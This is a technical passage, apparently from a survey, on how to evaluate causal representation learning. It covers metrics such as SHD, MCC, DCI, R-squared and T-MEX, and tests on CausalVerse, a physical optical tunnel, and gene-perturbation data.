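The SHD also needs a baseline, as the brain data for SuaVE showed. If the true graph has four arrows, a method that finds one of them and adds a false one has an SHD of 4, the same as an empty graph. The F1 score separates the two:

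F1 = 2 × correct arrows / ( 2 × correct + false + missing )

It is 0.33 for the method and 0 for the empty graph.

Even a perfect SHD does not show that the variables are right. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, simulated 100 linear systems with three variables, in which the first code was always a mixture of two variables and the other two codes were correct. A standard causal discovery program still returned the true graph in 77 cases. The noise in these systems was very small compared with the causal effects, so the percentage may not carry over to other systems, but the result shows that errors in the variables and errors in the graph need separate checks.

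### Testing the scores on hand-built codes

When a trained model gets a surprising score, the cause could be the model or the metric. Joshi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by not training encoders. They drew the true factors from a known distribution and calculated the codes from them with a formula, so they knew exactly how the factors were mixed and could attribute any failure to the metric. Most of their tests used 1,000 samples, five factors and five random seeds. Trained encoders may, however, have flaws that these formulas do not reproduce.

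**Correlated factors.** The MCC reached 0.97 for codes that mixed the factors. A small example shows how. Let z1 and z2 have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the codes be z1 + z2 and z1 + 2 z2. The two matched correlations are

corr( z1, z1 + z2 ) = √( (1 + ρ)/2 )

corr( z2, z1 + 2 z2 ) = (2 + ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ)

At ρ = 0 these are 0.71 and 0.89, so the MCC is about 0.80. At ρ = 0.9 they are 0.97 and 0.99, and the MCC is about 0.98. The codes contain the same mixture in both cases. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of such mixtures generally approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. This value is only a limit, so Yao and colleagues overstate the result when they write that such a mixture scores exactly 1.

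This matters most when factors cause one another, because a causal arrow normally makes its two variables dependent. The lamp and meter have a correlation of 0.89, and the same two mixtures of their standardised values would score 0.98. A stronger causal effect moves the score of mixed codes closer to perfect, so the MCC is worst at detecting mixing in the systems causal representation learning is meant for.

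DCI disentanglement, by contrast, fell almost to zero under moderate mixing, which made codes that kept all the information hard to tell from useless ones. R-squared was stable, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated factors, but it can support only a claim of affine recovery.

An encoder that kept only one of ten independent factors still had an MCC of 1, because this version of the score averages only over matched pairs. Dividing by the number of true factors, as in the formula above, would give 0.1. R-squared was also about 0.1.

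Joshi and colleagues report that DCI disentanglement stayed perfect with nine of the ten factors lost, and they give a proof for large samples. But elsewhere in the paper they describe it as declining steadily. The scaling of the importances may explain the difference. No code predicts a lost factor, so that factor's raw importances are close to zero and have no effect on the weighted average. If the software instead rescales each factor's importances to add up to 1, as the definition in *DCI-ES* requires, the one remaining code has importance 1 for all ten factors and its disentanglement is 0.

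Omitting a factor from a representation is harmless if the other factors determine it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines the resistance, and resistance and current determine the voltage, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. R-squared and DCI gave nearly perfect scores when an encoder omitted a factor that was the cube of another. No score reflected that an omission was harmless when the missing factor depended on two others together. The shadow in the Pendulum dataset depends on two other factors in this way.

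An encoder with more codes than factors may spread one factor over several codes, for example by representing an angle as its sine and cosine. Such codes keep all the information without mixing factors, but no single code correlates perfectly with the angle. The MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten. For codes that did mix the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the mixing remained. Of the overcomplete designs tested, only duplicated and rescaled copies of the factors kept all the main scores stable.

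**Random codes.** Numbers unrelated to the data should score 0. In a sample of n observations, however, the correlation between two unrelated variables varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The MCC selects the largest correlations, so with many codes to choose from, its expected value is roughly

√( 2 log m / n )

where the logarithm is natural. With 10,000 codes and 100 samples, this is √(18.4/100), or about 0.43. When there are few samples, the formula can be far too low. In one test with half as many codes as samples, random codes had an MCC of 0.83 where the formula gave 0.48.

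Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting the MCC when m/n, the ratio of codes to samples, exceeds 0.1. But their formula for the MCC of random codes does not depend on that ratio alone. It gives 0.21 for 10 codes and 100 samples, but 0.01 for 10,000 codes and 100,000 samples, although the ratio is the same. It is safer to generate random codes with the same m and n and compute their MCC directly. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, R-squared stayed close to 0 for random codes because it was computed on held-out samples, while DCI rose moderately when samples were scarce.

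### Features inside pretrained models

These problems are most severe when researchers look for known concepts inside a pretrained model. A layer of a language model may have 4,096 coordinates, while the researcher may have only a handful of concepts and a few hundred labelled sentences. With 400 sentences, even random coordinates would have an MCC of about 0.2.

Researchers often apply a sparse autoencoder to such a layer. This network rewrites the layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its usual training score measures how well the features reconstruct the original activity. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four designs explained 71% of the variation in synthetic data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. As with the ELBO, a good fit was poor evidence that the autoencoder had found the right variables.

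*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used synthetic data to compare common benchmarks with an MCC computed from the true features. Sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a few features, followed this MCC reasonably well but levelled off before recovery was perfect. At one setting, the SCR benchmark had a rank correlation of −0.64 with this MCC, so autoencoders that recovered the true features better tended to get worse scores.

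If the true features are unknown, one can compute the MCC between the codes of two training runs, as *ICE-BeeM* does for real images. A high MCC shows only that training gives reproducible results, which may still be wrong, as with Graph VAE's stable graph.

### Conditioning on the other true factors

Yao and colleagues propose the test-based measurement exclusivity score (T-MEX), which separates mixing from causal dependence. It starts with a table V of the factors each code should depend on according to the theorem. A statistical test then checks, for every factor zi and code ẑj, whether ẑj is independent of zi given all the other true factors. The results form a second table, and T-MEX is the number of entries where the two tables differ, so a lower score is better.

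In the lamp and meter example, a correct code for the reading is correlated with the brightness. But given the true reading, the brightness gives no further information about the code, so the test should find no link. The mixed code z2 + z1 still changes with the brightness when the reading is held constant. With enough data the test detects this, and T-MEX counts one error for a mixture with an MCC of 0.99.

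Even perfect codes won't always have a T-MEX of 0. If V has k zeros and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tests will produce up to 0.05k false alarms on average, plus an error for each real link they miss.

Yao and colleagues tested the score on a simulated system with three latent variables in which the code was supposed to capture only z1. They compared a fully trained model, a model stopped after 51 steps, and a copy of the trained model's code corrupted with small amounts of z2 and z3. The table shows averages over 50 datasets of 4,096 samples each.

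| Model | T-MEX | R-squared for z1 | R-squared for z2 | R-squared for z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| Corrupted | 2.00 | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 |

The trained model's code contains almost only z1, yet it predicts z2 and z3 well because z1 causes both. A reader relying on R-squared could therefore conclude that the code had captured all three variables. Yao and colleagues also used each code to correct for confounding by z1 when estimating the effect of one observed variable on another. The bias of these estimates followed T-MEX closely.

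The pattern was similar for real videos of ants from a randomised experiment. Among classifiers that recognised grooming with over 80% accuracy, those with a T-MEX of 0 gave less biased estimates of the treatment's effect than those with a T-MEX of 1. Here T-MEX tests whether a classifier's errors depend on the treatment, which accuracy alone does not show.

Like the older scores, T-MEX needs the true factors. It also counts errors without measuring their size, so with enough data a trace of mixing adds as much to the score as a complete mixture. No valid test of conditional independence can detect every kind of dependence between continuous variables, and the score may change with the choice of test. When other factors fully determine a factor, as they do the shadow in Pendulum, conditioning on them leaves no variation to test, so even a correct code would appear to have no link with that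 factor. Joshi and colleagues found that T-MEX also failed their criteria for dropped factors and surplus coordinates, and could not be computed on very small samples.

### Testing what happens after an intervention

With a simulator, we can remove the dependence between factors instead of correcting for it. If we disconnect the meter and draw its reading from an independent Gaussian with variance 1, the MCC of the mixed codes (z1, z2 + z1) drops from 0.99 to 0.85, while correct codes still score 1. Scoring the same encoder on a second test set with independently drawn factors is therefore an easy way to detect mixing, provided the encoder still works on such unusual images.

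Some older disentanglement scores rely on interventions, as *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) explains. One of them, the interventional robustness score, measures how much the code for one factor changes when other factors change. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* leaves this score out for causally related factors, because intervening on a cause must also change the code for its effect. For example, a correct code for the meter's reading should change when the lamp gets brighter. This objection does not apply if the simulator holds the reading constant while it changes the lamp.

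Other tests involve changing a code and examining the output, as in the comparison of CausalDiffAE with a model that had no graph. These tests also cover the decoder and the learned graph, which the MCC does not measure, but one cannot tell from a bad result which part failed.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of evidence in language models. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features responded to one concept (high DCI disentanglement), but it generally took about ten features to predict a concept as well as possible (low completeness).

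They then raised the feature most correlated with each concept and measured how the model's internal evidence for every concept changed. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the sum of the changes in all unrelated ones. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, so the side effects together were usually larger than the intended effect. Because the sum covers seven to nine other concept values, a typical single side effect was still smaller than the intended effect. But the researchers had expected few side effects of any kind, because disentanglement was high.

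The side effects arose because each feature influenced several concepts, not because the features interacted. When Mueller and colleagues raised two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R-squared of at least 0.98. One possible reason a feature influences several concepts is that the features that respond to a concept in the input are not the ones that control it in the output. The tests used artificial sentences and only four concepts, so they do not show how common such side effects are in ordinary text.

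### What an evaluation should report

Papers continue to rely on the older scores. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026), from October, uses the MCC and R-squared, eight months after Joshi and colleagues published their criticisms. The scores are still useful if a paper reports enough to interpret them:

- **The claim and the matching score.** State which equivalence class the theorem guarantees. A claim of disentanglement needs more than a high R-squared.
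- **The exact calculation.** Give the type of correlation or regression, whether two factors may share a code, and how the software scales importances.
- **The sizes.** Give the numbers of true factors, codes and test samples.
- **The dependence among the true factors.** Report their correlations and any factor that others determine. If possible, add a test set in which the factors are independent.
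- **Baselines.** Compute every score for random codes of the same size, and compare the SHD with that of an empty graph.
- **Results for each factor.** An average can hide a factor that the encoder lost.
- **The graph matching.** Explain how learned variables were paired with true ones, and whether the pairing used the graph. Report the SHD together with a score for the variables.
- **An intervention.** Change one variable, list the others that should respond according to the true graph, and measure which ones do.
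- **All the runs.** Show the spread over random seeds. If the paper reports a selected run, say whether the selection used the true factors.

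## Tests on realistic simulations and physical equipment

So far, researchers have mostly tested their methods on data they generated themselves, often to fit the assumptions of their own theorems. Two groups published more general tests in 2025. One test uses realistic images and videos rendered from known variables, and the other uses photographs of a real optical device with known settings.

### CausalVerse

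Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) released *CausalVerse*, a collection of about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos of 24 scenes. Four scenes show people in indoor settings, ten show physical processes, five show robots at work and five show city traffic. Each scene has between 3 and 129 latent variables. For each example, a program draws values for these variables according to the scene's causal graph, and a rendering engine turns them into an image or a video.

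In the physical and robotic scenes, the arrows in the causal graphs follow the laws of physics, and in traffic they also express rules such as stopping at red lights. For the pictures of people, Chen and colleagues made up the graphs, in which gender affects clothing, for example. They state that these graphs don't represent real causes.

In the Cylinder Spring scene, a cylinder of height h and radius r rests on a spring of stiffness k. Its mass m and the compression l of the spring follow

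m ∝ h r²

l ∝ m / k

so the graph has arrows from h and r to m, and from m and k to l. Neither equation contains noise. The scene has five latent variables but only three can vary freely, which violates the common assumption that every variable has noise of its own. Pendulum has the same problem.

Chen and colleagues ran four methods on three scenes of still images. Sufficient Change relies on differences between labelled environments, as iVAE and SuaVE do. Mechanism Sparsity favours models with few dependencies, Multiview aligns the codes of different views of one scene, and Contrastive Learning trains an encoder by comparing examples. A network trained on the true variables served as an upper bound.

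| Method | MCC, Ball on the Slope | MCC, Cylinder Spring | MCC, Light Refraction | Average R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true variables | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Sufficient Change, Contrastive Learning and Multiview kept most of the information about the true variables but left them mixed together. This is expected for the last two, because their theorems guarantee recovery only of blocks of variables. Sufficient Change is meant to separate the variables, but it needs at least 2n + 1 environments, where n is the number of variables whose distribution changes, and these scenes provided only four views. Mechanism Sparsity scored poorly on both measures, and the scenes were not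 designed to have sparse graphs.

Chen and colleagues tested how much the shortage of views mattered by generating a new version of Cylinder Spring with enough views for Sufficient Change. The MCC rose clearly. The new version has 40,040 images and the old one about 40,000, so the improvement did not come from a larger dataset.

They also altered the environments in the pictures of people, where each environment is a different room. Sufficient Change did slightly worse with one room instead of four. It did worse still with the wrong room labels, where its R-squared was −6.8, far worse than guessing the average every time. This matters in practice for any method that sorts data by environment, because real labels such as the day or the laboratory may not mark the changes that matter.

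Results on video were poorer. In one study, five methods for time series had an MCC of at most 0.25 on videos of a falling object and a robot, with R-squared between 0.49 and 0.65. Chen and colleagues note that the two best methods used sparsity or information from neighbouring frames. However, the best and worst MCCs differed by less than 0.09, and the comparison does not report the spread across runs. It also does not include a network trained on the true variables, so it is unclear how much of the failure is due to the encoder.

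*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* compared training tasks on CausalVerse under the same causal constraint. In one comparison, the MCC was 0.36 with a contrastive task, 0.16 with a task based on clustering the codes, and 0.08 with reconstruction of an intermediate layer. The choice of training task can therefore matter a great deal, even though identifiability theorems mostly don't cover it.

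All these scores concern the variables. CausalVerse supplies the true graphs, but Chen and colleagues did not score any learned graph against them.

### A tunnel with a lamp, two polarisers and a camera

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built their test around a physical device. A light source with red, green and blue LEDs sits at one end of a closed tunnel. The light passes through two polarising filters, which a motor can rotate, and reaches a camera. Other sensors measure the light at three points, the current the source draws and the angles of the filters. The five true variables are the brightness settings R, G and B and the filter angles θ1 and θ2.

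The optics are simple. Colour settings affect the pixels almost linearly until the camera overexposes, and by Malus' law the polarisers scale the light by

cos²( θ1 − θ2 )

When the two polarisers are 60 degrees apart, a quarter as much light gets through as when they are aligned. The brightness depends only on the difference between their angles, so turning both by 10 degrees leaves it unchanged. To recover each angle, an encoder must use subtler clues, probably including reflections from the rotating frames. A small network trained on 5,000 images with their true settings predicted all five variables with an average R-squared of 0.976, which shows that the images contain such clues.

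Unlike CausalVerse, the tunnel has real noise. The LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second and the sensor readings contain errors, and the polarisers affect how strong both effects are at the camera. This noise does not fit the usual model of a clean image plus an independent error.

The causal relations among the five settings are artificial, because a computer draws the settings from a structural causal model and then adjusts the device. The test therefore checks assumptions about the decoder, not about how natural causes behave. Gamella and colleagues expected a general method to work on such a simple system. They warn that failure here is a bad sign for harder problems, but that success would not guarantee success elsewhere.

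The researchers chose one method from each of three families, partly based on which had code available. They first checked that their set-up worked on synthetic data like that in the original papers. They also ran each method on noiseless images and sensor readings that a simulator of the tunnel produced from the same settings.

The contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues compares unpaired collections of images. It received 10,000 images from the undisturbed system and 10,000 from each of five interventions, each shifting the average of one setting. The relations between the settings were linear with Gaussian noise, as the method's theorem requires.

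On simulated images, its MCC was 0.89 and its SHD was 2.0. Gamella and colleagues kept as many learned arrows as the true graph has and counted a reversed arrow as two errors, so an SHD of 2 means that one arrow was wrong. A user without the true graph would not know how many arrows to keep. On real images, the MCC fell to 0.29 and the SHD rose to 7.6, or almost four wrong arrows per run, and five random starts gave very different graphs. None of the 54 combinations of settings tried raised the MCC above 0.36.

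A method by Yao, Xu and colleagues is designed to recover the variables that two kinds of measurement, or views, share. Pairing the camera images with sensors that respond only to the colours should recover R, G and B, and pairing them with an angle sensor should recover the angle it measures. The codes that each pair of views should share were specified in advance.

The method recovered the colours fairly well. In one set of runs, R-squared was 0.81, 0.71 and 0.88 for red, green and blue, but only 0.38 for each angle. The theory suggests the opposite result, because different colour settings can give similar sensor readings, which breaks an assumption of the theorem, while the angle sensors are almost perfect linear measurements. The encoders for the angle sensors learned their simple task, but the image encoder did not capture the angles well. The method performed about equally well on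 simulated data.

CITRIS received a time series of 100,000 steps, 80,000 of them for training, and was told which variable each intervention changed. It assigns a group of codes to each variable. On real data, a variable's own group predicted it with an average R-squared of only 0.09, while the highest score for predicting a variable from another variable's group was 0.62. On simulated data, the corresponding figures were 0.12 and 0.64, so CITRIS failed on both.

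Gamella and colleagues revised the paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multiview method, and others. They clarified when different settings produce different measurements and corrected a statement about R-squared. They still concluded that all three methods failed, apart from the multiview result for colours. No later method appears to have recovered all five variables.

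### Violated assumptions, failed training and too little data

A method can return the wrong variables for three reasons. If the data violate an assumption, a wrong answer may score best on the training objective however much data there is. If optimisation fails, the right answer scores best but training stops at a different one. If there is too little data, the right answer would score best on an unlimited sample, but a wrong one scores better on the available sample.

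The contrastive method gives the clearest example of a violated assumption. The simulator and tunnel experiments used the same settings, interventions and number of images, and differed only in how the images were produced. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, which may make the interventions harder to detect. The simulator also smooths away some fine reflections, so the comparison does not separate the effect of noise from that of visual detail. In CausalVerse, adding views to Cylinder Spring tested a different assumption on its own, the one about the number of environments.

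For the multiview method, poor optimisation is a more likely explanation. Removing the noise did not help, and the same image encoder recovered the angles with an R-squared of 0.993 when Gamella and colleagues trained it with labels. The encoder could therefore extract the angles from the images, but it did not learn to do this without labels. Gamella and colleagues more cautiously suspect a mixture of violated assumptions and failed optimisation, for both this method and CITRIS. They checked that the losses fell during training and searched over settings, but could not try every architecture or rule out a shortage of data. They have no specific explanation for the CITRIS result, and suggest a simpler test with only the three colours.

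None of the tunnel experiments varied the number of images. The supervised result shows there were enough images to learn the angles with labels, but learning them without labels may take more. The earlier simulation by Varici and colleagues is a cleaner test of sample size. When the relations and the decoder were linear, ten times as much data removed nearly all the errors in the graph.

When the true variables are known, one could diagnose why an unsupervised method failed to recover them by training a second encoder with labels and computing the method's loss for it. If this encoder has a lower loss on the training images than the one the method learned, optimisation failed. If its loss is higher on the training images but lower on a large set of new images, there was too little training data. If its loss is higher on both, the true variables do not minimise the objective, which points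 to a violated assumption.

Small choices also affected the results. The contrastive method worked only if the noise in the causal model averaged zero, which a user could not check without knowing the latent variables.

### Predicting the effects of gene perturbations

In biology nobody knows the true latent variables, so these checks are impossible and researchers usually test predictions instead. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) uses a Perturb-seq dataset that Norman and colleagues published in 2019. The dataset contains 8,907 untreated cells and 99,590 cells in which CRISPR activated one or two of 105 genes. The data are unpaired, and each cell is represented by the measured activity of 5,000 genes.

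The model is a VAE with a causal graph over the latent variables. To produce a virtual treated cell, it infers an untreated cell's noise terms, shifts the equation for one latent variable, recomputes the latent variables, and decodes the result. A network determines which latent variable each perturbation shifts and by how much. Training compares the virtual cells with real treated ones using the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two sets of samples differ. A penalty favours graphs with few arrows.

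The model predicts the effect of activating two genes by applying both shifts at once. Zhang and colleagues trained it on untreated cells and single-gene perturbations, and withheld all 112 gene pairs. They scored the predictions by R-squared, once over all 5,000 genes and once over the 20 genes whose activity the perturbation changed most.

| Perturbation | R-squared, all genes | R-squared, 20 most affected genes |
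|---|---|---|
| One gene, seen in training | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Two genes, never seen together | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The single-gene scores mostly measure fit to the training data, since Zhang and colleagues withheld test cells for only 14 of the 105 genes. The scores for pairs test generalisation. For some pairs the model generated the wrong kind of cell, perhaps because the effects of the two genes are not simply additive.

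A score of 0.98 over all genes overstates how well a model predicts the effects of a perturbation, because genes differ greatly in their normal activity and the model gets credit for reproducing those differences. If they have 50 times the variance of the changes a perturbation causes, a model that predicts no change at all has an R-squared of 1 − 1/51, or about 0.98. The score for the 20 most affected genes is more informative. A useful baseline for both scores would be the sum of the changes measured for each gene separately.

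Even perfect predictions would not confirm the graph. In the lamp and meter example, suppose one perturbation raises the brightness by 1 and another raises the meter's error by 1. The causal model predicts that both together raise the reading by 2 + 1 = 3. The rival model without an arrow also predicts 3, because its decoder does the doubling instead. The two models make the same prediction for every combination of shifts, and a penalty on arrows would favour the wrong model.

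The identifiability theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which covers certain polynomial decoders, excludes this case because it requires that no linear combination of latent variables can cancel an intervention's effect on the variables just downstream. In the linear example, subtracting twice the brightness from the reading cancels that effect. If the reading depends on the square of the brightness, no such subtraction removes the effect of changing the lamp's variance. Under a further condition that keeps direct arrows from disappearing, the whole graph can be recovered, although each variable may stay mixed with others. It is not known whether gene programmes meet these conditions, and good predictions do not show whether they do.

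The reported graph came from a smaller model than the one that made the predictions. The prediction model had 105 latent variables, one for each targeted gene. For the graph, Zhang and colleagues reduced the number until the perturbations used every latent variable, which left seven groups of genes. They then trained the smaller model several times and kept the graph with the fewest arrows. Its links from the gene DUSP9 to MAPK1 and to ETS2 agree with findings by Norman and colleagues, but the model puts MAPK1 and ETS2 in the same group, so a single arrow represents both links.

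Later work gives further reason to judge prediction and discovery separately. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) introduces PerturbedVAE, which separates the signals specific to a perturbation from the rest of a cell's activity. PerturbedVAE also reached an average R-squared of 0.98 over all genes on 112 unseen pairs, so this score can't show which of the two latent models is closer to the truth. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025) notes that established predictors such as GEARS and scGen do not try to identify a latent graph.

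Perfect interventions, which disconnect a variable from its causes, would test an arrow more directly than combinations of shifts. If a model's decoder has absorbed the effect that the arrow represents, the model can't represent a disconnected meter as a simple reset of one variable. Zhang and colleagues model CRISPR activation as a shift, which leaves a gene programme connected to its causes, so their 112 pairs do not include such a test.
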